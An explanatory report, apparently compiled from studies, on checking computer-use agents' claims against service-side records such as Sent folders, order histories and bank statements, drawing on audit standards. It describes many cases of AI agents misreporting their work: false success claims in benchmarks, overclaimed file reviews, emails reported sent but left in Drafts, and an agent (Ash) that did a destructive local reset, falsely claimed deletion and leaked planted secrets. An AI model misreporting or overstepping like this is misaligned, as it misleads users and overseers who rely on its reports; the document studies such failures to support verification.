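# Service-side records as independent evidence of what a computer-use agent did

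## What is a service-side record, and what makes it independent of the agent?

A service-side record is an entry that an online service itself writes when something happens on a customer's account. For example, a mail provider keeps copies of the messages a customer sends, a shop lists orders, and a bank lists payments. Many services also keep pages of recent activity, logs of sign-ins and, for organisations, audit logs, which are chronological lists of events that usually only administrators can open.

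People have long used these entries to check bills and spot strangers in their accounts. They can also use them to check the work of computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate websites or applications as a person would, by reading the screen or page, clicking and typing. When an agent reports that it has placed an order, the user can compare that report with the shop's order history. The usefulness of the comparison depends on how independent the history is of the agent, and on practical matters such as how soon an order appears there.

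### How a computer-use agent acts

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Its software captures the page, the AI model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and captures the new page. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent takes screenshots of a virtual browser window and uses them to click buttons, fill out forms and move around websites. If a site requires a login, the agent pauses while the user takes over the browser, signs in and hands control back. Cookies, the small files by which a site recognises a browser that has already signed in, persist between sessions.

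Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes a browser extension that acts in the user's own copy of Chrome instead of a separate browser, on sites where the user has already signed in. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions the user grants when installing it. One lets the extension read the text of web pages, and another, called "debugger", lets it click, type and take screenshots.

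In both designs, the service receives requests that carry the user's own sign-in. The agent's actions therefore appear in the user's account history, where they may look just like the user's own. An agent without the sign-in leaves fewer records. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in the Atlas browser, in which the agent used no existing cookies. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. A purchase made in logged-out mode might appear in the shop's own records but not in the user's order history.

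Users do not necessarily watch the agent work. Anthropic lets them choose whether Claude asks permission before acting or works on its own, running a safety check before each step. In the side panel of Anthropic's Cowork product, the default is "Automatically approve", which means Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval. A user who keeps that default will often have to find out afterwards what the agent did.

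### Three sources on what happened

In a hypothetical task, a user asks an agent to buy a kettle for at most $40, email the landlord about a repair, and cancel a streaming subscription. A few minutes later, the agent reports that it has done all three.

That closing message is the agent's report, its account to the user of what it did. The report is quick to read and covers the whole task, but the model that did the work also wrote it. If the model misread a page, the same misreading can affect the report. Agents sometimes produce a false success, claiming a task is complete when the service's state shows it is not.

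The agent's trace is the step-by-step log, with screenshots, that the agent's own software keeps. For the landlord's email, it might contain a click on "Send" and a screenshot of the page right afterwards. The trace is better evidence than the report because the software made it during the work and a person can inspect it for mistakes the model missed. However, OpenAI captures no screenshots while the user controls the browser, so the trace has no pictures of the user logging in. The trace also ends with the session, so if a shop accepts an order and cancels it the next morning for lack of stock, the last screenshot will still show a confirmation page.

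For the same email, the service-side record is the copy in the mail provider's Sent folder. That copy doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the page. The agent clicks "Send" in a browser, but the message is sent only when the provider's own data changes, and only the provider can record that change. For the kettle and the subscription, the records are the shop's order history and the streaming company's account page. The payment for the kettle should also appear in the records of a bank or card company, which has separate systems from the shop's.

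### The older reasoning from auditing

Financial auditors have long dealt with a similar problem. A company's managers say that certain sales took place and that certain money is in the bank, and the auditor has to decide how far to rely on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, sets the rules on audit evidence in its standard *AS 1105*. Under that standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and an original document is more reliable than a copy or a digitised version.

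Under the same standard, inquiry of a company's personnel does not by itself give an auditor enough evidence to support a conclusion. A user who asks an agent "are you sure you sent it?" is making the same kind of inquiry.

Many other countries base their rules on ISA 500, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The British version, the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), contains much the same ranking but adds that documents are more reliable than oral statements. For example, it prefers a written record made during a meeting to a later oral account of what people discussed. An agent's trace is roughly comparable to the written record, and its report to the later account.

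The FRC warns that generalisations about reliability have "important exceptions", and that an independent source may be unreliable if it is not knowledgeable. Auditors may also need to consider whether the company can influence the outside source, and what disclaimers the source attaches to its information. They cannot simply accept the outside source when it conflicts with another, because the PCAOB requires them to perform whatever procedures are necessary to resolve the conflict. More evidence also cannot make up for poor quality, so twenty screenshots of the same confirmation page add little to the first.

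Neither standard gives error rates for the different kinds of evidence. The ranking is a professional rule, and the reason to apply it to software is that separate sources tend to fail for separate causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that among tasks an agent has not completed, it claims success in 10 per cent of cases and the service's record wrongly contains an entry in 1 per cent. If the two errors are unrelated, the report and the record will both be wrong in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of cases, or one in a thousand. If one misunderstanding causes both errors, the figure can be as high as one in a hundred, because the record then goes wrong only when the report does too. The argument applies whether the agent is dishonest or merely mistaken.

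The direction of the check also matters. The FRC illustrates this with money a company owes. An auditor can find overstated debts by examining the debts the company has recorded, but to find omitted debts, the auditor has to look elsewhere, for instance at unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. An agent's report can likewise overstate or omit what the agent did. A user who looks for each of the report's three claims in the services' records may discover a claim with no matching record, but will not discover a fourth action that the agent never mentioned. To find that action, the user has to start from the records and check them against the report. Matching in both directions is called reconciliation.

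The wording of ISA 500 may soon change. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) released a draft revision for comment until 15 December, and its work plan (IAASB, 2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for a final text. The existing wording remains in use until then, and New Zealand reissued it in February as XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026). The Australian standard-setter's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026) summarises the proposals. Auditors now have to consider the reliability of information. Under the draft they would have to evaluate it, using attributes such as accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The draft also treats information as audit evidence only once an auditor has applied some procedure to it, so an order history that no auditor has examined would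 not yet count.

### Four questions about independence

Whether a record is independent of the agent depends on who writes it, who can change it, who fetches it, and which screen the user reads it on.

When an agent places an order with a shop, the shop's software writes the entry. The agent supplies clicks and typed text, and the shop supplies the order number and the time. Many entries contain information from both the agent and the service. In a sent email, the provider supplies the time of sending and the agent supplies the wording, so the sentence "I have attached the photographs" proves that the agent wrote those words, but not that it attached the photographs. Storing an entry on a service's computers doesn't make it independent of the agent. If an agent typed "landlord emailed" into an online notebook, the entry would still be only the agent's own report.

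Whoever writes the record must also be in a position to know what happened, as the auditors' condition requires, and preferably has no stake in the answer. A card company knows how much a customer paid a shop, so its record is good evidence of the payment but poor evidence that the customer bought a kettle. A streaming company knows whether it has closed a subscription, but it earns money from every subscription that stays open. If the user and the company dispute the cancellation, a bank's list of later charges comes from a more neutral party.

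An agent in the user's session can generally change a record in any way the user could on the same page. It can delete messages from the user's mailbox, but it should not be able to remove a line from a bank statement, because account holders cannot do that themselves. Auditors worry about a company's influence over the source of evidence, and an agent's influence can be more direct, since a company under audit cannot normally edit its bank's files. An agent can also remove evidence without intending to. If the user asks it to tidy a mailbox, it may delete the only copy of a message it sent an hour before.

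Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, a recent PCAOB rule, covers electronic information, such as cash receipts or purchase orders, that a company received from an outside source and then gave to its auditor. It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must find out where the information came from and what the company did with it, and must then test either the information itself or the company's controls over it. The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) describes a company that receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank, converts the format and stores the result in its own system. The auditor may not simply accept the data because they came from the bank. One acceptable test is to compare a selection of the payments with the bank statements.

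An agent that opens the order history and tells the user "the order is there" is in the same position as that company. The shop wrote the record, but the user has only the agent's description of it, and a model that misread the checkout page may misread the history page too. The errors are then related, and much of the gain calculated above disappears. To keep that gain, the user has to open the record personally or have the service send it directly. Auditors use the second method in external confirmation, where a third party such as a bank replies in writing straight to the auditor.

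Even if the user opens the order history personally, the page may be misleading if the agent controls the browser. Software with enough control over a browser to click and type in it may also be able to change what a page displays. The permission makes this possible, but that is no evidence that any product does it. Ordinary faults can also mislead, such as an out-of-date page or a tab that belongs to a different account. The remedy for both is a separate channel, which is a device or connection that the agent does not control, such as the shop's app on the user's phone.

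Few people will go to that trouble for every errand, and auditors do not either. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), an auditor may skip the separate test when, given the risk and the importance of the information, there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has modified it in a way that makes it unreliable. The PCAOB's staff give the example of many small supplier invoices that a company stores as received. By the same principle, the purchase of a $40 kettle needs less checking than a transfer of someone's savings.

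### Five measures of a record

A record can be wholly independent of the agent and still be of little use if it arrives late or leaves out the action in question. Five measures describe practical qualities like these.

Completeness is the share of actions of a given kind that appear in the record. If someone sends 50 messages and 48 of them appear, completeness is 96 per cent. The total number of actions has to come from outside the record, typically from a test in which someone performs a known number of actions and counts the entries. Completeness also has to be measured separately for each kind of action, since a sign-in log might include every sign-in but none of the messages the agent sent afterwards. The more complete a record is for a kind of action, the more strongly a missing entry suggests that the action did not happen.

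Lag is the time between an action and its appearance in the record, and retention is how long the record stays available. If an action takes place at time t, the lag is L, and the service keeps the entry for a period R after it appears, then the user can find it only between t + L and t + L + R. Someone who looks too early may mistake a slow record for a missing one, and someone who looks too late finds nothing because the service no longer keeps the entry. The FRC notes that when a company keeps electronic information only for a limited period, auditors may have to ask it to retain the information or do their work while the information still exists.

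Service-side records differ in who can access them. The account holder can open some immediately, an organisation's administrator can open others, and some stay inside the service. Even the fullest record of a session does not help a user who cannot get it. Auditors have easier access, because a company under audit expects them to ask its bank for confirmation.

Attribution is whether the record shows who or what performed the action. An entry may identify only the account, or also the device or program that used it. For the landlord's email, a copy in the Sent folder would show that a message left the user's account, but not whether the agent or the user sent it. Because the agent works inside the user's own sign-in, even a highly complete record with almost no lag may lack that information.

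## How often do agents' reports disagree with what the service holds?

The worked example in the previous section assumed that an agent claims success in 10 per cent of the tasks it has not completed. That figure was invented, and most measured shares are much higher. Researchers measure this share on simulated services, where they can check the agent's claim against the database once the agent stops. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for real shops, banks or mail providers.

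### Failed runs that end in a claim of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' reports with the service's records in runs from tau2-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. The agent represents an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, and another program plays the customer. The agent changes bookings or issues refunds by calling functions in the company's software. When the conversation ends, a script checks whether the company's database matches the state the task called for. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of the runs had failed.

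Advani searched the closing messages of failed runs for set phrases to find false claims of success. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of completion, and phrases such as "I cannot" as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A hand check of 200 failed runs gave the same label in 91.5 per cent of cases.

| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
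|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs. The 616 false successes make up only about 6 per cent of all runs. A user who sees only the agent's report needs to know what share of its success claims are wrong. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, that share would be 616 ÷ (616 + 8,146), or about 7 per cent, and about 11 per cent for the airline alone. An agent that fails more often will make more false claims, even if it admits the same share of its failures.

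The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its false successes, Qwen tended to explain why the requested action should have worked without checking whether it had.

The study's script fails a run whenever the database differs from the required state, so an agent that reports a refund can be labeled a false success whether it refunded the wrong amount or nothing. A customer checking a real account would therefore have to compare the amount as well as look for an entry.

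Advani also made the comparison without relying on the wording of agents' reports. AppWorld simulates personal apps for email, calendars, payments, music and shopping, and its agents can finish a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field. In 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, from the only two agent designs that ever wrote "fail", agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8 per cent). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from the GPT-4 era, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. It does show that false reports of success are more than a by-product of searching for phrases.

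In many of AppWorld's false successes, the agent only read data, such as payment cards or past transactions, and then declared the task done. On a real service, such a run would leave no order or payment in the service's records. False claims of success made up 65.2 per cent of failures in the simulated Amazon tasks and 94.5 per cent in the Spotify ones. Advani suggests that a failure is harder to hide when the task requires an order or a payment.

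### When someone else can check

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the company's data. In the telecom tasks, which include fixing a customer's device, the simulated customer can also act and check the state independently. If the agent claims to have restored a connection, the customer may be able to reply that the phone still doesn't work. Only 15 telecom runs, or 3 per cent of the failures, ended in false success.

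The low figure could be explained by an independent check that prevents false claims or corrects them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis and does not claim causation. Only one setting allowed such a check, 15 cases is a small sample, and the telecom tasks differ from the others in ways that might also explain the gap. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) cites the result to support a similar conclusion, that a model's own progress report is unsafe to rely on alone when trusted software events could establish the same fact. The citation adds no new evidence about telecom.

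*Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience of a tool was out of date. In the runs with complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failures ended with a reply that the task was done. In one group of 350 of these runs, 184 made their first change in the old way and did not read the result back, and 183 of those failed. Another 97 made the same mistake but did read the result back, and 94 of those succeeded. The runs with a check may have differed in other ways too, though the gap is very large. Reading the state does not always help. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two browser runs in which the agent gave its final answer while evidence against that answer was visible.

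### Agents that click and type

The agents in Advani's study called software functions directly, whereas computer-use agents also have to find and operate the right controls on a page. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) tested such agents on six mock sites, including a marketplace, a grocery service and a rail booking site. Each site keeps its own log of events, such as an item being added to the basket. A task counts as complete only if the log contains every required entry with the right details.

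The researchers ran 152 tasks with 24 combinations of model and harness, the software that presents the page to the model and carries out its actions. They separately recorded whether each run ended with the agent signaling that it had finished. The table shows five of the combinations. Its last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of "finished" signals that came from incomplete tasks.

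| Model and harness | Signalled "finished" | Complete in the log | Wrong "finished" signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenManus | 100.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenManus | 100.0% | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| Fara-1.5-9B, screenshots only | 57.2% | 63.8% | 13.8% |

With OpenManus, GPT-5.6 Luna signalled that it had finished every task, but the log supported only 59% of those claims. Because the signal followed every run, it could not distinguish successes from failures. The same model's signals were far more reliable with OpenHands, so a model's false-claim rate depends partly on the software around it. Each combination of model and software ran through the tasks only once, so small differences are uncertain.

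Agents can also fail to report tasks they have completed. Fara-1.5-9B, which works from screenshots alone, completed 97 tasks but signalled completion on only 75 of them. A user who assumed from the missing signal that an order had failed might ask for it again and receive two.

Results on desktop tasks were similar. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of desktop agents. The agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success on 64 of them. The other seven runs ran out of steps or stopped at a content filter, and the agent did not declare failure in any of them. Of its 331 claims of success, 19 per cent were false. In one failed run the agent wrote, while still working, that it should declare the task infeasible, and then marked it as done.

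A small test by one developer shows how such a report can arise. An agent using the Llama-3.3-70B model was given the task of logging in to a practice website. It typed the user name and password and clicked "Login". A "Logout" link appeared, and the agent correctly cited it as proof that the login had worked. It then clicked the link and logged itself out. The "Login" link came back, and in its closing report the agent cited that link as proof of success.

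Llama failed this task while claiming success in 34 of 89 runs, and the rate varied between 10 and 60 per cent across sessions. Two other models passed the task in all 20 of their runs. The rate is weak evidence about agents in general, because the developer wrote and ran the test alone and the company hosting Llama has since withdrawn it.

The case exposes a difficulty with service-side records. A sign-in log would have supported the agent's claim, because the sign-in took place. The user would have had to see a later sign-out entry or check the current state of the session to discover the mistake. The same problem arises when an agent places an order and then accidentally cancels it.

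### Why a second model is a weak check

Instead of checking the service's records, a user or company could have another language model read the agent's trace and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on a sample of tau2-bench runs and scored them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

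No judge exceeded 0.65 under any of the instructions Advani tried. Some judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, and did no better. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages, which can lead them to repeat the agent's mistake. Three of them scored runs that ended by claiming completion 0.27 to 0.36 points more favourably than runs that ended by admitting failure, whatever the actual outcome.

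On AppWorld, the best score was 0.54, which is harder to interpret because the sample contained only false successes and admitted failures. A judge that correctly marked every run as a failure could also score about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lowest score, 0.27, is more informative because it means the model usually found the false successes less suspicious than the admitted failures. Advani attributes the judges' errors on AppWorld to long, complex sequences of actions, which the judges took as signs of success even when the agent had changed nothing.

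A simple classifier based on word patterns did better than the best language-model judge on tau2-bench. People reviewing the 10 per cent of runs it scored as most suspicious would catch 72 per cent of the false successes, against 13 per cent using the judge. But half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which runs to review, and checking the system's state directly when the stakes are high.

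*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that one older judge of web tasks wrongly passed at least 45 per cent of failed runs, and another at least 22 per cent. The paper's own judge, which compares the screenshots with a list of criteria for each task, wrongly passed between 1 and 8 per cent of failed runs. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Its evidence still comes from the agent's trace and final answer, not from the service.

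Access to the application's state also helps automatic checks agree with people. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic checks with human verdicts on 120 runs. A script that read the application's state agreed with the human verdict on 113 runs, and a language-model judge agreed on 95.

### Claims about work that leaves no entry

Some false claims concern work that a service would not normally list. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five tasks that involved reviewing collections of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or planning a software team's work. They tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. One model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

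The researchers compared each closing report with the agent's trace, not with the state of a service. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the model. By this lenient measure, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 52.8 per cent of these runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in a further 27.5 per cent it did not disclose the gap. The combined share of misleading reports ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

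Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 per cent for runs that had opened every file. A language model sorted the closing reports, but it was given a list of the unread files, so it did not have to infer from the reports which files the agent had skipped.

These rates come from demanding tasks, which Smyth and colleagues developed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The result still matters for a user who asks an agent to compare every price or read every email before acting. An order history or Sent folder does not record what the agent only looked at, so the trace is better evidence for that part of the work.

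Developers have also noticed the problem. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, include scores for "false completion claims". In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work in its card for GPT-5.6. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 22.58 per cent of the episodes of misalignment, not of the sessions.

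*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3 per cent of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated the success of the task. In some, the agent had inferred from an intermediate step or a limited test that the result worked. A computer-use agent makes a similar inference if it clicks "Send" and concludes that the email has arrived.

### Live websites

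Tests on live websites are more realistic, but they leave the same gap. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 153 everyday tasks, such as purchases and bookings, on 144 real platforms. The best of eight models completed 33.3 per cent of them. Many failed runs reached the final confirmation step without submitting anything, so a screenshot taken near the end might look much like one from a successful run.

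To avoid real purchases, ClawBench's software intercepts the final request before it reaches the company, so there is no service-side record of the order to compare with the agent's report. ClawBench mainly measures whether the agent did the task, not whether its report was true.

Other live tests may give agents too much credit. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) found that five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 points lower on an offline version of a set of live-web tasks than in published results for the live version. Differences between the two versions could explain part of the drop, but *Mage-VL-Cowork* also warns that judging from screenshots alone can pass an agent that claims success while the database shows an empty cart or an unsubmitted booking.

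Simulated services avoid that problem because researchers can read the whole database or log as soon as the agent stops. An ordinary customer sees only the pages the service provides, possibly after a delay. Researchers can therefore use simulations to measure how often a report is wrong, but not how often the error would be visible in a real order history. Simulated services are also designed to record every action under test, whereas a real service's records may be incomplete.

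The rates could be higher or lower on real accounts. Emelyanov and colleagues leave anti-bot defences, real payments and changing page content out of their mock sites, and all of these could cause further failures. But test designers tend to choose tasks hard enough to separate good agents from poor ones, and many household errands are easier. To find out, researchers would have to let agents place real orders and send real emails from accounts the researchers own, then compare the agents' reports with the services' records over the following days.

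## What does a mailbox prove about email an agent says it sent or deleted?

An email is one of the easier things to check on a real account, because the user can open the Sent folder without asking anyone. The copy of the email to the landlord should show the wording, recipients, any attachments and time of sending, and it is good evidence that the mail provider accepted the message. It does not show that the landlord received or read it. Some settings also let a message go out without saving a copy, or make a message that is still waiting to go out look sent.

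### From draft to delivery

Exchange Online is the mail service behind many organisations' Outlook accounts. Microsoft's developer documentation lists what happens there to messages that programs send through Microsoft Graph, an interface that lets software use a mailbox without clicking through its pages. The details may differ when an agent clicks "Send" in Outlook.

When a program sends a message, Exchange Online creates an item in the Drafts folder, copies the wording, recipients and attachments into it, and returns the code "202 Accepted" before doing most of the work. According to Microsoft's reference page for the send command, the code does not mean processing is complete, so an agent that reports "sent" because it received the code is reporting too early.

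A transport service then copies the draft into its own system. If the copying fails, the service puts a non-delivery report (a bounce) in the sender's Inbox. If it succeeds, Exchange Online moves the original from Drafts to Sent Items. An entry in Sent Items therefore records that the transport service has accepted responsibility for the message.

The transport service checks the recipients' addresses after the message moves to Sent Items. If an address is invalid, the service sends the sender a non-delivery report. Even if the address is valid, an organisation's policies may reject the message because of its content. A message to a misspelt address can therefore sit in Sent Items looking like any other. The user has to compare the address in the copy with the landlord's real one, because there may be no non-delivery report if the misspelt address belongs to a stranger.

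A sent message travels to the recipient's mail server, which may belong to another company. The sender usually gets no notice when that server accepts it. Exchange Online produces a delivery report only if the sender asked for one, and the recipient's mail program might not send a read receipt.

Failed deliveries are easier to see because Gmail emails the sender a notice from "Mail Delivery Subsystem", often with the subject "Delivery Status Notification (Failure)". Google tells users to check both Inbox and Spam for it. The usual causes include a wrong address, a full recipient inbox and a message that triggers the recipient's spam filter. Personal Gmail accounts can also send only 500 emails a day, a limit an agent could reach if asked to email a long list of people.

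A bounce can take hours or days to arrive, so an Inbox with no bounce an hour after the agent finishes is weak evidence of delivery. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* advises waiting a few hours for an error to find out whether a recipient got a message. In a 2020 post on Google's help forum, *Delivery incomplete There was a temporary problem while delivering your message*, a user quoted a Gmail notice that the service would keep trying for another 46 hours, though Gmail may have changed that period since. The lack of a bounce is better evidence after several days, although the message may have gone to the landlord's spam folder. A reply from him would confirm delivery.

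### Messages that are still waiting

When someone clicks "Send" in Gmail, "Message sent" appears at once, next to an "Undo" button. The button can cancel the message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings. A screenshot of "Message sent" in the agent's trace therefore shows that the agent clicked "Send", but not that the message went out, because a later click could have cancelled it. That could happen by accident, as in the login test described earlier. Checking the Sent folder after 30 seconds avoids the problem.

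Outlook's delays vary more. Outlook.com lets users hold each message for 5 or 10 seconds. Outlook for Mac allows up to 120 seconds, according to Microsoft's *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac*. Classic Outlook, the older Windows program, allows a rule that holds all outgoing mail for up to 120 minutes. Until then, the messages stay in the Outbox, the folder for mail waiting to be sent. Microsoft notes that the program must be online and connected for the delayed messages to go out. If the user closes the laptop soon after the agent reports success, the message to the landlord may still be in the Outbox the next day.

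Gmail keeps scheduled messages in a separate "Scheduled" folder and, according to Google's *Schedule emails to send*, may send them a few minutes late. Canceling one turns it into a draft. The new version of Outlook keeps scheduled messages in the Drafts folder until they are due to go out, so a message there may be scheduled, or the agent may have written it and never sent it. The user should open the message before deciding that the agent failed, because if the agent sends it again, the landlord could get two copies.

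In a post on the website of EPC Group, a firm that advises companies on Microsoft products, a consultant writes that he asked Perplexity Computer, an agent that works in connected accounts, to draft and send several emails. The agent reported them as "Sent at 12:05 PM CST", but he found them in the Drafts folder. When he confronted the agent, it wrote that it had lied about sending emails "in this session and earlier".

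This is one person's account, without published logs, and his firm sells services for checking agents. Its strongest evidence is that he looked in the mailbox. The agent's confession is itself just an agent's report, so it does not establish that earlier messages also failed to go out. He recommends treating any message as unverified if Microsoft Graph cannot find it in Sent Items. "Unverified" is the right word because a message can be sent without a copy being saved there.

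### Messages that leave no copy

When a program sends mail through Microsoft Graph, the optional "saveToSentItems" setting controls whether the sender's mailbox keeps a copy. The default is to save one, but the first example on Microsoft's reference page turns saving off, so a developer who copies the example unchanged will build software that leaves nothing in Sent Items.

Some business software does the same by design. ADITO, a German maker of such software, documents that its automated processes don't store sent mail in Sent Items unless the customer turns on a setting. When someone sends mail on a colleague's behalf, the copy may be in the colleague's Sent Items. According to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*, an administrator can choose to always save a copy in the Sent Items of the person named as the sender.

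The Outlook program has its own settings for saving sent mail. Microsoft's *Email sent using Outlook aren't saved to the Sent Items folder* explains that a user can stop Outlook from saving sent messages and that an organisation can control the option by policy. Microsoft's *Change where sent email messages are saved* describes an option to save a reply in the same folder as the message it answers. If the landlord's earlier email was in a folder called "Flat", the agent's reply could be there too.

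An agent can also write to someone without using the user's mail provider. If it fills in the contact form on the landlord's website, the message goes out from the website, and the user's mailbox has no copy unless the site emails one back.

How much a copy missing from the Sent folder proves depends on how the agent sent the message. If it clicked "Send" on Gmail's own website, Outlook's and Microsoft Graph's settings don't apply, and a missing copy is fairly strong evidence that the message did not go out or that someone has deleted it. If the agent used a desktop program or another company's software, the user should check the settings before drawing that conclusion. Microsoft explains the Outlook and Graph settings but doesn't say how often sent mail goes unsaved, so it is unclear how complete a typical Sent folder is.

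### Deleted messages

An agent that says it has deleted an email may only have moved it to the trash. Gmail keeps deleted messages there for 30 days and then removes them permanently, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. Anyone using the account, including an agent, can remove them sooner by choosing "Delete forever" or emptying the trash. In accounts run by an organisation, administrators can restore permanently deleted messages, though not drafts, for a further 25 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*.

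Outlook.com and Outlook on the web also keep deleted mail for 30 days in a folder called Deleted Items. Messages that leave this folder go to a hidden one, Recoverable Items, for another 30 days. An organisation's administrator can set different periods. Outlook can also be set to empty Deleted Items whenever the user signs out, so a message can leave that folder without anyone choosing to remove it.

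A user can check an agent's claim against the hidden folder. In classic Outlook, the recovery window's "Deleted On" column shows the date when each item left Deleted Items or was permanently deleted. The user can compare that date with the time of the agent's session. The folder does not open in a phone's browser, so a user who relies on a phone as the separate channel will need another computer.

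Once a message is gone from both its folder and the trash, the folders look the same whether the agent deleted it, someone else did, or it was never there. Deleting a message also doesn't remove copies from other people's mailboxes. If the agent deletes an angry email to the landlord from the user's Sent folder, the landlord still has it.

### The Proton Mail case

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that claimed to have deleted an email after deleting only its own access to the mailbox. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other software. The agent that made the claim, Ash, used the model Kimi K2.5 and had a Proton Mail account. It handled its mail through software on its own virtual machine instead of clicking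 through web pages, so it was not working as a computer-use agent in this case.

Natalie, a researcher who was not Ash's owner, gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret. Ash later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its setup was incomplete. It suggested partial solutions, but she kept pressing. Ash then found that it could reset the whole email account on its own machine, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and did so again when Ash checked with her. Ash did the reset and reported, "Email account RESET completed."

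The reset removed Ash's local mail set-up, so Ash could no longer read or send email, and its owner, Chris, had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The reset did not affect Proton's servers. Ash claimed it had deleted the secret, but Chris saw the email in the mailbox on Proton's website.

The next day Chris asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. Ash wrote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that "Nuclear options work". Another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". The two agents' posts agreed about a deletion that never took place.

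Chris could find the mistake because he looked at the provider's copy. Ash's machine no longer showed any email, but a broken connection would have looked much the same. The provider's copy is the record, and a mail program's view of it can be outdated, incomplete or missing. To check a sent or deleted message, the user should open the mailbox on the provider's website or in its app.

An agent can also misreport what the provider's copy of a mailbox contains. In another test from the study, a researcher who was not the owner asked an agent called Jarvis to list all the emails received in the past 12 hours. It listed six. When the researcher asked it to check, it returned 18 conversations, which Shapira and colleagues describe as the complete list. During the same exchange, on the chat service Discord, Jarvis passed on a Social Security number and a bank account number that the team had planted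 in the mailbox. A Sent folder does not record disclosures made over chat.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often they occur. The Proton Mail case is still better documented than the consultant's, because the paper includes the conversation with Ash and a named person checked the mailbox.

### Gmail, Outlook and iCloud compared

iCloud is Apple's mail service, and many people read it in another company's program. Outlook connects to it through IMAP, a common method for reading mail held on another provider's server. With an IMAP account, the user can turn off Outlook's saving of sent messages entirely. Microsoft suggests doing so when every sent message appears twice. If the provider does not save a copy itself, the same setting leaves none. Microsoft also states that Outlook for Mac's scheduled sending does not work with iCloud accounts,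 and the new Outlook for Windows does not offer it for any IMAP account. The table's iCloud column covers only mail sent from Outlook, because Apple sets the rules for its own apps and servers.

| | Gmail | Outlook | iCloud, used through Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
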